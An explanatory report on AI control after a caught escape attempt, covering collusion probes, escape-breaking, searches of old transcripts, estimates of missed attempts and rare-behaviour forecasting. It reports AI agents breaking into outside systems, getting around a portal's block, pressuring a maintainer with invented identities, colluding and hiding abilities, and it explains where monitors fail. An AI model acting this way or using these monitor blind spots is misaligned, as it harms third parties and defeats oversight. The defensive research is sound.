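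Approving another agent's work under a rule that is impossible to follow is very different from attempting to escape. When Cahyono repaired the channel so that complete logs fit, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. They had adapted to a broken rule and showed no sign of a wider aim.

### Finding the other instances that saw the signal

Once a replay has confirmed a signal, investigators can search the inputs of other instances for it and rerun each instance with the signal removed. If an instance joined the escape attempt without seeing the signal, investigators may have missed another signal.

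A text search finds exact copies of a message but may miss reworded ones. Researchers have tried to detect collusion from activations instead, mostly using NARCBench, a benchmark by Rose and colleagues. In its main task, two of the four agents on a committee have private instructions to steer the vote. Probes separated colluding committees from honest ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00). In tasks with a different structure, such as sabotaging a code review, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false alarm rate.

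Mohsin and Rahman (2026) suspected that collusion probes detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to collude. To test this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, they added agents that received the same instruction but refused. A probe built by the NARCBench method couldn't distinguish the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained to separate the two groups reached an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the agents' context.

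This is a serious flaw for an investigator looking for culprits, but less of a problem for one who wants to know which instances saw a signal. Another detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. But it also flagged 76% of agents with honest private instructions and 19% of those with none, so it could at best shorten the list of agents to examine more closely.

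To look for a signal of the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices partly separated agents that colluded from those that refused, even without the instruction in view (AUROC 0.73). As a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Adding more examples of agents that colluded did not help.

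Detection is weaker still when nobody has told the agents to collude. In the game by Shi and colleagues, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed the arrangement openly. Rose and colleagues ran the same game and found such reasoning in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, possibly because they looked at the agents' stated reasons and private reflections. Their best probe method reached 0.73. They could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or judged badly.

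A method that needs no examples of collusion would suit a developer with only one case. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to list the concepts active in each agent, then looks for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest. In the simplest version of the method, with four agents, a concept scores 1 for a pair if it is active only in those two, 0.5 if it is also active in one other agent, and 0 if it is active in all four. The full method weights each concept by its strength and averages over several rounds.

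Across four models, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.92 on the committee task, compared with 0.99 for probes trained on labelled examples. On tasks where the agents had different jobs, its AUROC fell to 0.52, because honest agents with related jobs also share concepts. The programmer, reviewer and operator in the hidden-account case have different jobs, so the method would probably fail on them.

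Molinari and Bettineschi also report that 86% of colluders held concepts such as deception or remorse before replying, compared with 33% of the same agents when given honest instructions. The two groups had different instructions, which is the flaw Mohsin and Rahman identified. The researchers also chose the words for these concepts partly from the colluders' readings, which inflates the gap.

Their causal test is stronger evidence. In a card game, one agent signalled to another whether the count was low or high. When the researchers swapped the receiving agent's internal pattern for "negative" with its pattern for "hot", the agent read 57% of the low signals as high, up from 2%. Swapping random patterns had no such effect. A developer could make a similar edit to find out whether an operator acts on its reading of a message.

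### Testing a new model with the old signal

After confirming a signal, the developer can repeat the four conditions on a retrained or successor model. If the old model joined in 35% of runs with the signal and the opportunity, and the new one joins in 1%, training may have removed the tendency to escape, or the new model may not understand the signal or may recognise the case. The developer can partly check whether the new model understands the signal by asking it, in a separate conversation, what the sentence in the notes means.

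The results with the opportunity alone matter just as much, because models differ in how readily they join in. When Cahyono kept the reward on and paired a colluding agent with a fresh agent of a different model, collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. With two fresh agents from the same mix of models, it formed in 38 of 90. A colluding partner clearly helped, but much of the collusion would have happened without one.

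If the case leaks into the new model's training data, the model may behave well only in that scenario, or learn a ready-made signal for later use. Rose and colleagues warn that AI models may have access to any public research, through training data or web searches. Preventing leaks therefore conflicts with the duty to disclose a catch. The developer could publish what the model attempted but withhold the exact signal and transcripts, and let outside investigators read them in confidence. It should also keep some variants of the case entirely private. If the new model refuses the published case but joins in the private ones, the case has probably leaked.

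### Escape-breaking

A scheming model may hide its abilities, for example by deliberately failing to find flaws in software, but it has good reason to use them fully during an escape attempt. Redwood Research therefore suggests "escape-breaking", which means showing the model a signal that an escape is under way, or staging a whole escape until the model believes it is free, and then measuring what it can do.

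Suppose a model finds 30 of 100 planted flaws in an ordinary test and 55 in a staged escape, where it needs the flaws to reach the weights. If an equally urgent message about ordinary work raises the score only to 33, the model was probably holding back in the ordinary test. If the staged escape doesn't raise the score, the model may not have been holding back, or it may not have believed the escape was real.

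The developer could then try to get the model to put this effort into its normal work. Reinforcement learning alone may not be enough, because it can reward only the solutions a model tries, and a model that is holding back never tries its best ones. Redwood Research proposes collecting good solutions from staged escapes, training the model to imitate them without the staging, and then applying reinforcement learning. This works only for tasks whose results are easy to check, because otherwise the developer can't tell a good solution from a sabotaged one.

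The main danger is that a model that schemed only occasionally may learn to scheme consistently. Mohsin and Rahman show how easily imitation can pass on a goal. They trained a model on the replies of colluding agents, after removing the instruction to collude. In new scenarios, agents using that model voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while agents using the original model never did. Solutions to software problems might pass on much less of the goal than those replies, which contained the collusion itself, but nobody has measured how much.

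Redwood Research would therefore limit this training to a separate copy of the model and to tasks with little potential for harm, such as writing test attacks against a weaker monitor. It advises against using a model for ordinary work while the model believes it is escaping, because suspicious actions would then be normal for that model, and monitors and human reviewers would struggle to pick out the dangerous ones.

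## Searching old records for earlier attempts

Once a developer has used a caught attempt to improve its monitors, it can run them over its old transcripts. Redwood Research proposes this as a way to find earlier escape attempts that failed without anyone noticing. The search might also turn up an attempt that succeeded, which would be the most urgent discovery because a copy of the weights could have been outside the company for months.

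Attempts found this way are also especially useful for testing and training monitors. The old safeguards missed them, so the developer can learn from them what its monitors are bad at. Variants of a caught attempt often don't reveal this.

### How the search works

The quickest search is for traces of the caught attempt itself. In the example of the hidden administrator account, investigators can search every stored transcript and log for the account's name. This may reveal other instances that knew about the account, but it won't find an earlier attempt that used a different account.

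To search old records, the developer needs the improved monitor. The developer should first list every run, for example from its records of computer use, and check that it has a transcript of each. It then sets the monitor's threshold using innocent work from the same period as the transcripts, because tasks and tools change, and a threshold that suits this month's work may raise far more false alarms on last year's. The monitor scores every transcript, a second check filters the ones it flags, and people read those that remain. If a case still looks like an attempt, investigators can rerun it on the model that produced it, provided the developer kept the weights. They also look for outside evidence of whether the attempt succeeded, such as records of network traffic.

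A search can take weeks and use the whole record, including what happened after an action, while a live monitor has to judge the action before anyone knows what will follow. Creating an account may look routine on the day but suspicious a month later, when someone uses the account to log in to the server that holds the weights.

Some failed attempts leave little evidence in any one transcript. If an instance working as a programmer plants a hidden account and no other instance uses it, the only trace is a few lines of code. The developer can spot such attempts more easily by grouping transcripts that involve the same file or account and scoring each group as a whole. It also needs to keep a record of the actions its safeguards replaced, because a log of the commands that ran will contain only the harmless replacements.

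### False alarms at scale

Real attempts are probably rare, so even a very accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent work. Suppose a developer has 10 million transcripts, 20 of which contain a real attempt. Its improved monitor has 80% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It passes the flagged cases to a second, independent check with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate:

| Stage | Real attempts remaining | Innocent transcripts remaining |
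|---|---|---|
| All records | 20 | 9,999,980 |
| After the improved monitor | 16 | About 10,000 |
| After the second check | About 14 | About 100 |

After the first stage, only about one in 600 flagged transcripts contains a real attempt. If a person needs half an hour for each, reading them all would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. The second check raises the share to one in eight and cuts the reading to about 57 hours. It also misses another one or two real attempts, so the search as a whole finds 72% of them.

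If there were only two real attempts, reviewers would still have to read about 100 innocent transcripts to find one or both, because the workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate and the number of records.

The second check has to be independent of the first, or it will repeat the same mistakes. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 false alarms are authorised hacking exercises, and the second check flags all of those too. About 300 innocent transcripts then reach the reviewers instead of 100.

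However, two checks that work very differently may disagree about real cases as well. A search that required Anthropic's offline monitor to flag a transcript both with and without the model's reasoning would probably have dropped the incidents involving Mythos 5 and the internal research model. The first stage should therefore accept a flag on either version of the transcript.

If the searching model is a copy of the deployed model, it could also recognise an old attempt and deliberately not report it. Using a weaker, trusted model for part of the search reduces this risk.

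### Three ways to save money

Running a large model over every old transcript after each catch could be expensive. Redwood Research thinks a developer could get most of the benefit at a much lower cost, and makes three proposals.

One option is for the developer to save a small sample of the model's activations during normal use and apply an improved probe to them later. Redwood estimates that saving one layer's activations at one in every thousand tokens would take about 25 times as much storage as the text alone. This estimate fits a model with 12,500 activations per token in that layer, stored at two bytes each, if 1,000 tokens of text compress to about 1,000 bytes. Saving the same layer at every token would take 25,000 times as much storage as the text.

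Saving activations for only one token in every 1,000 can easily miss a brief decision. If the intention to escape is visible for only 50 tokens, the chance that one of them was saved is 5%. An intention that stays visible throughout a 20,000-token attempt would appear in about 20 samples. The developer could improve its chances by also saving the activations just before each action the model takes. However, it has to choose in advance which layer's activations to save, and the improved probe may work best on a different layer.

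The saved sample is most useful for a first pass over all the records, because scoring it takes little compute. If the developer still has the old weights, it can then recompute the full activations for the highest-scoring transcripts. It may need a separate probe for each model, since a probe built for one model usually doesn't work on another's activations.

Redwood also suggests running the improved monitor on only the 10% of cases that a trusted model ranks as most suspicious, which cuts the monitor's cost by 90%. This should work well for attempts that were suspicious enough for the old safeguards to block but not to trigger an investigation, because these will already have high scores. It is much worse for attempts that looked innocent. If the same trusted model was used for monitoring at the time, the developer is relying on it to pick out attempts it already missed.

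Suppose the top tenth contains 15 of the 20 real attempts. With 80% recall, the improved monitor finds 12 attempts, compared with 16 in a full search. The developer could also check a random 1% of the other nine million transcripts, but that sample would have only about a 5% chance of containing any of the five remaining attempts. Random checks can reveal that the ranking is missing hundreds of attempts, but they will rarely find any if it is missing only a handful. Ranking the transcripts a second time with the model's reasoning removed might recover some attempts that ranked low because the reasoning contained a false excuse.

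The last proposal is to search less often as catches accumulate, so that the number of searches grows only logarithmically with the number of catches. For example, the developer could search after the first, second, fourth, eighth and sixteenth catches.

Under this schedule, a developer who learns something from the ninth catch doesn't use it to search old records until the sixteenth. If the ninth reveals a new route, such as copying the weights from a backup, earlier attempts by that route stay hidden until then. The wait could be long if better safeguards make catches rarer, and the sixteenth may never come. A developer could follow the schedule for attempts that resemble earlier ones but search at once when a catch reveals a new route. Text searches for account names and addresses take little enough work to run after every catch.

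### What Anthropic found

Several AI companies searched their records in 2026 and found serious incidents that nobody had noticed. The models were trying to complete assigned tasks, and none of these incidents is known to have been an attempt to escape for good. But they show how long evidence of unauthorised access to real systems can go unnoticed in a developer's own records.

Anthropic started its search because of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began looking on July 23 for signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The search covered 141,006 test runs. The earliest incidents dated from April, so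 they had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion. In one incident, the model had taken login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Until Anthropic's search, the company that owned the database had no warning that it needed to replace those credentials.

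The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". The offline monitor's failure on the Mythos 5 transcript partly supports the complaint. Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox, and reports that they reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

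The July search also missed a case. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search because there were so many transcripts and it was in a hurry to disclose, and the agents overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, according to Financial News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Case of 'AI Hacking External Systems'* (2026).

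A better monitor would still have missed any attempts in transcripts that the search never reached. If a search covers 90% of the records and the monitor has 80% recall, the developer finds 72% of the attempts at best, assuming the missing records are typical. The developer also has to keep its records long enough. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, it would have lost the January case before anyone looked.

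That case would also have been hard to find by reading the model's reasoning. The model described its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and considered that it might be attacking an unrelated party in only 1%. It never questioned whether it had permission. It also tried to abandon the task eight times, which a monitor could easily mistake for caution.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from non-cybersecurity tests and training environments. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

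The first stage suited these incidents because an internet address appears in the record whatever the model believes or claims about it. But it could miss an attempt that stayed inside the company's network, such as copying the weights to an internal server. The second stage relied on Claude to judge other Claude models, and a false excuse can mislead Claude.

Finding all four known incidents is a useful check, but four is a small sample. Even if the four were chosen at random, a search that finds only 47% of such incidents on average would find all four about 5% of the time. These four were probably easier to find than a random sample, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

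Anthropic could search the same records to answer new questions. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no breaches like OpenAI's of Australian government websites.

### Google and the Australian portal

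Google confirmed in September that one of its models had broken into outside systems during a test in May. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, says only that Gemini got into several systems by guessing login credentials. It does not say what led to the discovery, when Google made it or which records Google searched. The break-in could have gone unnoticed for up to about four months.

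OpenAI discovered the Australian case through its review of the Hugging Face attack, in which it had already found four more services that the agents accessed. The company extended the review to what a spokesperson called "misaligned model activity", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In August it found that a model had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. The model had been researching spending on medicine for an internal test. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the model got around the block and viewed non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

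The intrusion had gone unnoticed for about two months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's account, says it was discovered in mid-August in a search of earlier training and evaluation activity. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the breach and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the official investigation to find out why.

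OpenAI has since widened its search. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which would cover the seven months before the Medicare intrusion.

Most of the criticism in Australia was about what OpenAI did after the search. It waited until September 10 to notify the government, then emailed a public inbox. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI apologises for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

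A developer needs to do some checking before it reports flagged transcripts, because most are false alarms. But the affected organisation may hold the best evidence, such as its own server logs, and it can't protect itself until it knows. Once a person has read the transcript and seen a model get past a block on a real website, there is a strong case for telling the owner, even if the developer can't yet explain what happened. Kwon accepted this at the inquiry, saying it is better to inform people even with partial information. The News International reports that by then OpenAI had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours.

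## Estimating how many attempts went unseen

A search of old records finds some attempts that the safeguards missed, but doesn't show how many are left. A developer deciding whether to keep using the model needs an estimate of the total, because every missed attempt was another chance for the model to get out. The estimate depends mostly on the detection probability, p, the chance that the developer catches a given real attempt in actual use.

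### From one catch to a number missed

Suppose the developer catches each attempt with the same probability p, independently of the others, and stops using the model at the first catch. On average the model makes 1/p attempts, and the last of them is the catch. The expected number missed is therefore

1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p.

The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for the chance that an attempt succeeds before the first catch, with a 1% chance of success per attempt:

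| Chance of catching an attempt (p) | Average number missed | Most missed in 95% of cases | Chance that the model got out before the catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 2% |
| 10% | 9 | 28 | 9% |
| 1% | 99 | 298 | 50% |

The actual number of missed attempts can be far from the average. When p is 10%, the developer misses six or fewer about half the time, but occasionally misses dozens.

The calculation changes if the developer asks about a fixed period, such as a month in which the model kept working and the developer caught one attempt. The developer then needs a prior over how often the model makes attempts, and a flat prior treats every rate as equally plausible before seeing the evidence. Let x be the average number of catches per month at a given rate. The chance of exactly one catch is x·e^(−x), and the average of x weighted by that chance is 2. If each attempt has a 10% chance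 of being caught, an average of two catches per month implies a rate of 20 attempts per month, of which the developer would miss 18 on average.

The catch could have come at any point in the month, so on average nine of the 18 missed attempts came before it and nine after. But the flat prior also implies nine missed attempts in a month with no catch, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. A prior that favours low rates, with weights proportional to one over the rate, gives nine missed attempts instead of 18 for the month with one catch.

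A developer that has no idea what p is faces a bigger problem. If it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of at least m misses before the first catch is the average of (1 − p)^m over all those values, which is

1/(m + 1).

So there is a 50% chance of at least one missed attempt, a 10% chance of at least nine and a 1% chance of at least 99. The average number missed is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit because p could be close to zero. If the developer can rule out values of p below 1%, the average falls to about 3.7, so even a rough lower bound on p is very useful.

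### Planted attacks

The most direct way to measure p is to plant test attacks among the model's real work and count how many the safeguards catch. If they catch 60 of 100, then p is about 60% for attacks of that kind, with a 95% interval of 50% to 69%. But real attempts may differ from the planted ones. If the safeguards catch only 20% of real attempts, the expected number missed before the first catch is four, compared with less than one at 60%.

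Test cases are often easy to tell from real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but gave that label to only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A monitor could react differently to a planted attack with similar cues than to a real attempt, and a deployed model that noticed the cues might not go along with the attack at all.

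The developer can reduce the problem by planting attacks in copies of real work. An agent's work is hard to copy convincingly because the replies the agent gets depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had one model imitate these replies and a second model, the judge, try to pick the real record from each pair of real and imitated records. The basic imitation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from random guessing, when the imitating model was also given the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services.

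This makes the surroundings realistic, but someone still has to invent the attack, and one based on the caught attempt will probably be easier to catch than most.

### The overlap between two monitors

A developer can also estimate the total without planting anything, by running two monitors over the same records. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

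Suppose monitor A finds 12 real attempts, monitor B finds 8, and 4 of them are on both lists. A found 4 of B's 8, so its recall appears to be 50%, and its own 12 should be about half the total:

12 × 8 / 4 = 24.

A standard correction for small samples gives a slightly lower figure:

(12 + 1)(8 + 1)/(4 + 1) − 1 = 22.4.

Together the monitors found 16 different attempts, so about six to eight went unseen. The standard error of the total is about 5, so a true total of 30 would not be surprising. People have to confirm every case on both lists, because a false alarm on one list looks like an attempt that the other monitor missed. Wijk and colleagues used similar logic when they sampled messages from the agents' board to see how many they could trace to a transcript.

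The formula assumes that A is no more likely to find an attempt that B found than one that B missed. If the monitors tend to miss the same attempts, the estimate is too low. Suppose the model made 40 attempts, and in 16 of them it gave a false excuse that fooled both monitors. The counts of 12, 8 and 4 could all come from the other 24 attempts, and the formula would give 24 instead of 40.

Monitors built on language models probably share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) shows that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, which suggests the problem will grow. A developer would do better to pair a model that reads transcripts with a different kind of monitor,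 such as a rule that watches network traffic.

Monitors can also be too different. If they rarely catch the same attempts, as happened with Anthropic's offline monitor when it ran with and without the model's reasoning, the estimated total will be too high. If they catch none of the same attempts, the simple formula divides by zero.

### Random audits

People can also read a random sample of transcripts in full. Suppose they read 3,000 and find no attempts. If a share r of all transcripts contained one, the chance of this result would be

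(1 − r)^3,000,

which falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.1%. But 0.1% of 10 million transcripts is 10,000, so the audit can't rule out thousands of attempts. If the reviewers would recognise only half of the attempts they read, the limit doubles to 20,000.

To bring the limit down to 20 attempts, perfect reviewers would have to read 1.5 million transcripts without finding one. At half an hour each, that is 750,000 hours.

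Reading mostly suspicious transcripts helps reviewers find attempts, but it gives them a poor upper bound on how many there were. Suppose they spend 2,000 of their 3,000 readings on the 100,000 most suspicious transcripts and the other 1,000 on the remaining 9.9 million. If they find no attempts, the upper bound for the suspicious group is about 150. For the rest, it is now almost 30,000, because they read so few of those transcripts.

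Redwood Research suggests that a model that makes many attempts will probably reveal itself early. If the model makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over its deployment, and people carefully oversee the first 0.25% of its work, the chance that at least one attempt falls in that part is

1 − 0.9975^1,000 ≈ 92%.

If the reviewers recognise half of the attempts they see, they have about a 71% chance of noticing at least one. Seeing none early on is therefore fair evidence against 1,000 attempts, but only weak evidence against smaller numbers. With 50 attempts, the chance that at least one falls in the first 0.25% is only 12%. The argument also fails if the model can tell that its deployment has just begun and waits.

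### Easy and hard attempts

So far p has been the same for every attempt. Suppose instead that a model makes 10 easy attempts, each with a 90% chance of getting caught, and 40 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. The developer catches about nine easy attempts and two hard ones. If it assumes that p is 90% throughout, it estimates a total of

11 / 0.9 ≈ 12.

It believes it missed one attempt, but it missed 39.

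A second monitor doesn't solve the problem. If it has the same strengths and weaknesses but makes its errors independently, it also catches 11 attempts. Both monitors catch about eight of the same attempts, nearly all of them easy, so the capture-recapture estimate is about 15. The estimate fails when the same attempts are hard for both monitors to catch, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

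The developer does better if it can sort its catches by difficulty and weight each one by 1/p. Nine easy catches then count as 9/0.9 = 10 attempts, and two hard ones count as 2/0.05 = 40, which gives the correct total of 50. However, one hard catch more or fewer changes the total by 20, and there is a 13% chance that the developer catches no hard attempts, in which case its estimate leaves out all 40. A kind of attempt that the safeguards almost never catch would also be missing from the estimate.

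The developer also has to decide what counts as one attempt. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI could look for all of them once it had traced the attack to its systems. If OpenAI counted each agent as a separate attempt, its detection rate would look excellent, even though it had noticed a single attack late. Counting separate plans gives a less misleading rate but a much smaller sample.

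### The UK institute's 122 runs

Developers rarely get to check such estimates against a full count. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came close to having a full count in July 2026, when it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break through a simulated network, but some also acted against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed every run using automated scans and expert analysis.

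AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused the code. The counts by model were:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
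| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The overall rate of 8% depends on how many runs each model got, so it doesn't describe any particular model. The intervals are also too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

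The case also gives a rough value for p. AISI describes a single alert, raised by its general security monitoring when one agent sent data through the Tor anonymity network. The review then found nine more affected runs. If no other run raised an alert, live monitoring caught one of the ten affected runs, so p is about 10%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 40%. This estimate may be slightly low, since AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and some of them might have triggered alerts later.

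None of these rates applies to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI adds that the agents had instructions to act as cybersecurity experts. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. A developer that applied the 8% to 10 million ordinary transcripts would get an absurd estimate of about 800,000 cases.

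The agents also didn't try to break out of their sandbox, so the rate doesn't measure escape attempts even for this exercise. AISI concedes that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. It is now auditing its past evaluations for similar cases.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer also needs to know how often the model would attempt an escape in future work. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast rates of misbehaviour for OpenAI's models before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour as their forecast for the new model.

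Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates. The worst forecast was for how often GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulation and the real system, which better engineering could reduce. For GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

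Escape attempts are harder to forecast this way because they are probably much rarer. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The check against real use can also miss careful attempts. Williams and colleagues used the same AI graders to score simulated and real conversations, so any attempt the graders can't recognise will be missing from both counts, and the forecast will look accurate.

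*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast behaviour that has not appeared in testing. A model that refuses a request today might comply once in 10,000 tries, so the researchers measured the probability that each prompt would produce the behaviour and studied how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

Let Q(n) be the probability for the worst prompt that one would expect among n. The researchers found that −log Q(n) usually shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They estimated this factor from the ten highest probabilities in a small test and used it to extrapolate. Suppose a developer applies the method to situations in which a model might try to escape, and the factor is 0.75:

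| Number of situations (n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Chance of an attempt in the worst situation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5% |

The developer has tested 1,000 situations and probably seen no escape attempts. According to the forecast, a million situations will probably include one in which the model attempts to escape about one time in 20.

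Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its weights, under up to 100,000 system prompts (instructions that set a model's role). The forecast probability of the worst answer was off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one.

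Choosing an answer on a form is much easier than attempting an escape, and the model may answer differently from how it would act. The researchers' forecasts extended at most a thousand times beyond their test data and assumed that the prompts in actual use would resemble the tested ones.

The probabilities are also hard to measure. Jones and colleagues could often calculate the chance of one specific answer directly, but an escape attempt can take many forms, so the developer has to rerun each situation many times and count the attempts. If the chance is 0.01%, the developer needs about 10,000 runs to see a single attempt.

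Importance sampling can reduce the work. The developer alters the model's activations to make the behaviour common, then corrects for the change. For example, if the altered model attempts an escape in 20% of runs, and each of those runs is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, the original's rate is

0.2 / 2,000 = 0.01%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method on harmful answers from small open models. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also showed that a clean test is weak evidence of safety. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of harmful requests harmfully, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. Even harmless rewording of a request could change the probability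 of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the developer should measure many versions of each situation.

Importance sampling can fail badly if the altered model prefers a different route from the original. Suppose the original model mostly copies the weights from a backup, while the altered one almost always uses stolen logins. The samples will contain few or no backup attempts, and the estimate will usually be far too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and proposes changing the model in repeated steps to avoid it. Other researchers are adapting these methods to larger models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for ten open models and two frontier ones, though for excessive use of computing resources rather than escapes.

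The extrapolation in the table has a similar weakness, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) demonstrates with real prompts. The paper uses the method of Jones and colleagues to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, in one example by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

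Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast fails when real use contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test lacks. The highest test scores then come only from common inputs, so extending their trend does not reveal the rare ones. They propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the trend. In their main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. Like any training, it would change the model that investigators are studying.

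Staged situations could leave out any in which a scheming model is confident that nobody is testing it, and a forecast based on them would then be too low however many the developer ran. Redwood Research raises a related problem with real records. A low rate of attempts so far doesn't give much confidence that the future number will be low, because the model's work and opportunities will change. These methods are therefore more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

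### Does a catch raise or lower the estimated risk?

All these uncertainties feed into the decision about whether to continue, as Redwood Research's earlier example shows. Its full set of invented inputs also includes the chance of an escape before the next catch:

| | Before the catch | After the catch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is scheming | 25% | 100% |
| Chance that a schemer escapes before the next catch | 5% | 1% |
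| Chance that a schemer ever escapes | 10% | 2% |
| Overall risk of escape | 2.5% | 2% |

The 5% comes mostly from judgement. In the example, a red team tests the safeguards before deployment. It escapes in 0.5% of trials, and in another 9.5% it neither escapes nor gets caught. Redwood Research raises the 0.5% to 5% because the red team may have overlooked good strategies or the test may have been unrealistic.

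The overall risk falls only if the catch lowers the schemer's chance of escape by a larger factor than it raises the chance of scheming. In the example, the chance of scheming rises fourfold and the chance of escape falls fivefold, so the margin is small. The result changes easily with other inputs:

| Initial chance of scheming | Risk before the catch | Risk after, if a schemer's chance of escape falls to 2% | Risk after, if it falls only to 5% |
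|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 2% | 5% |

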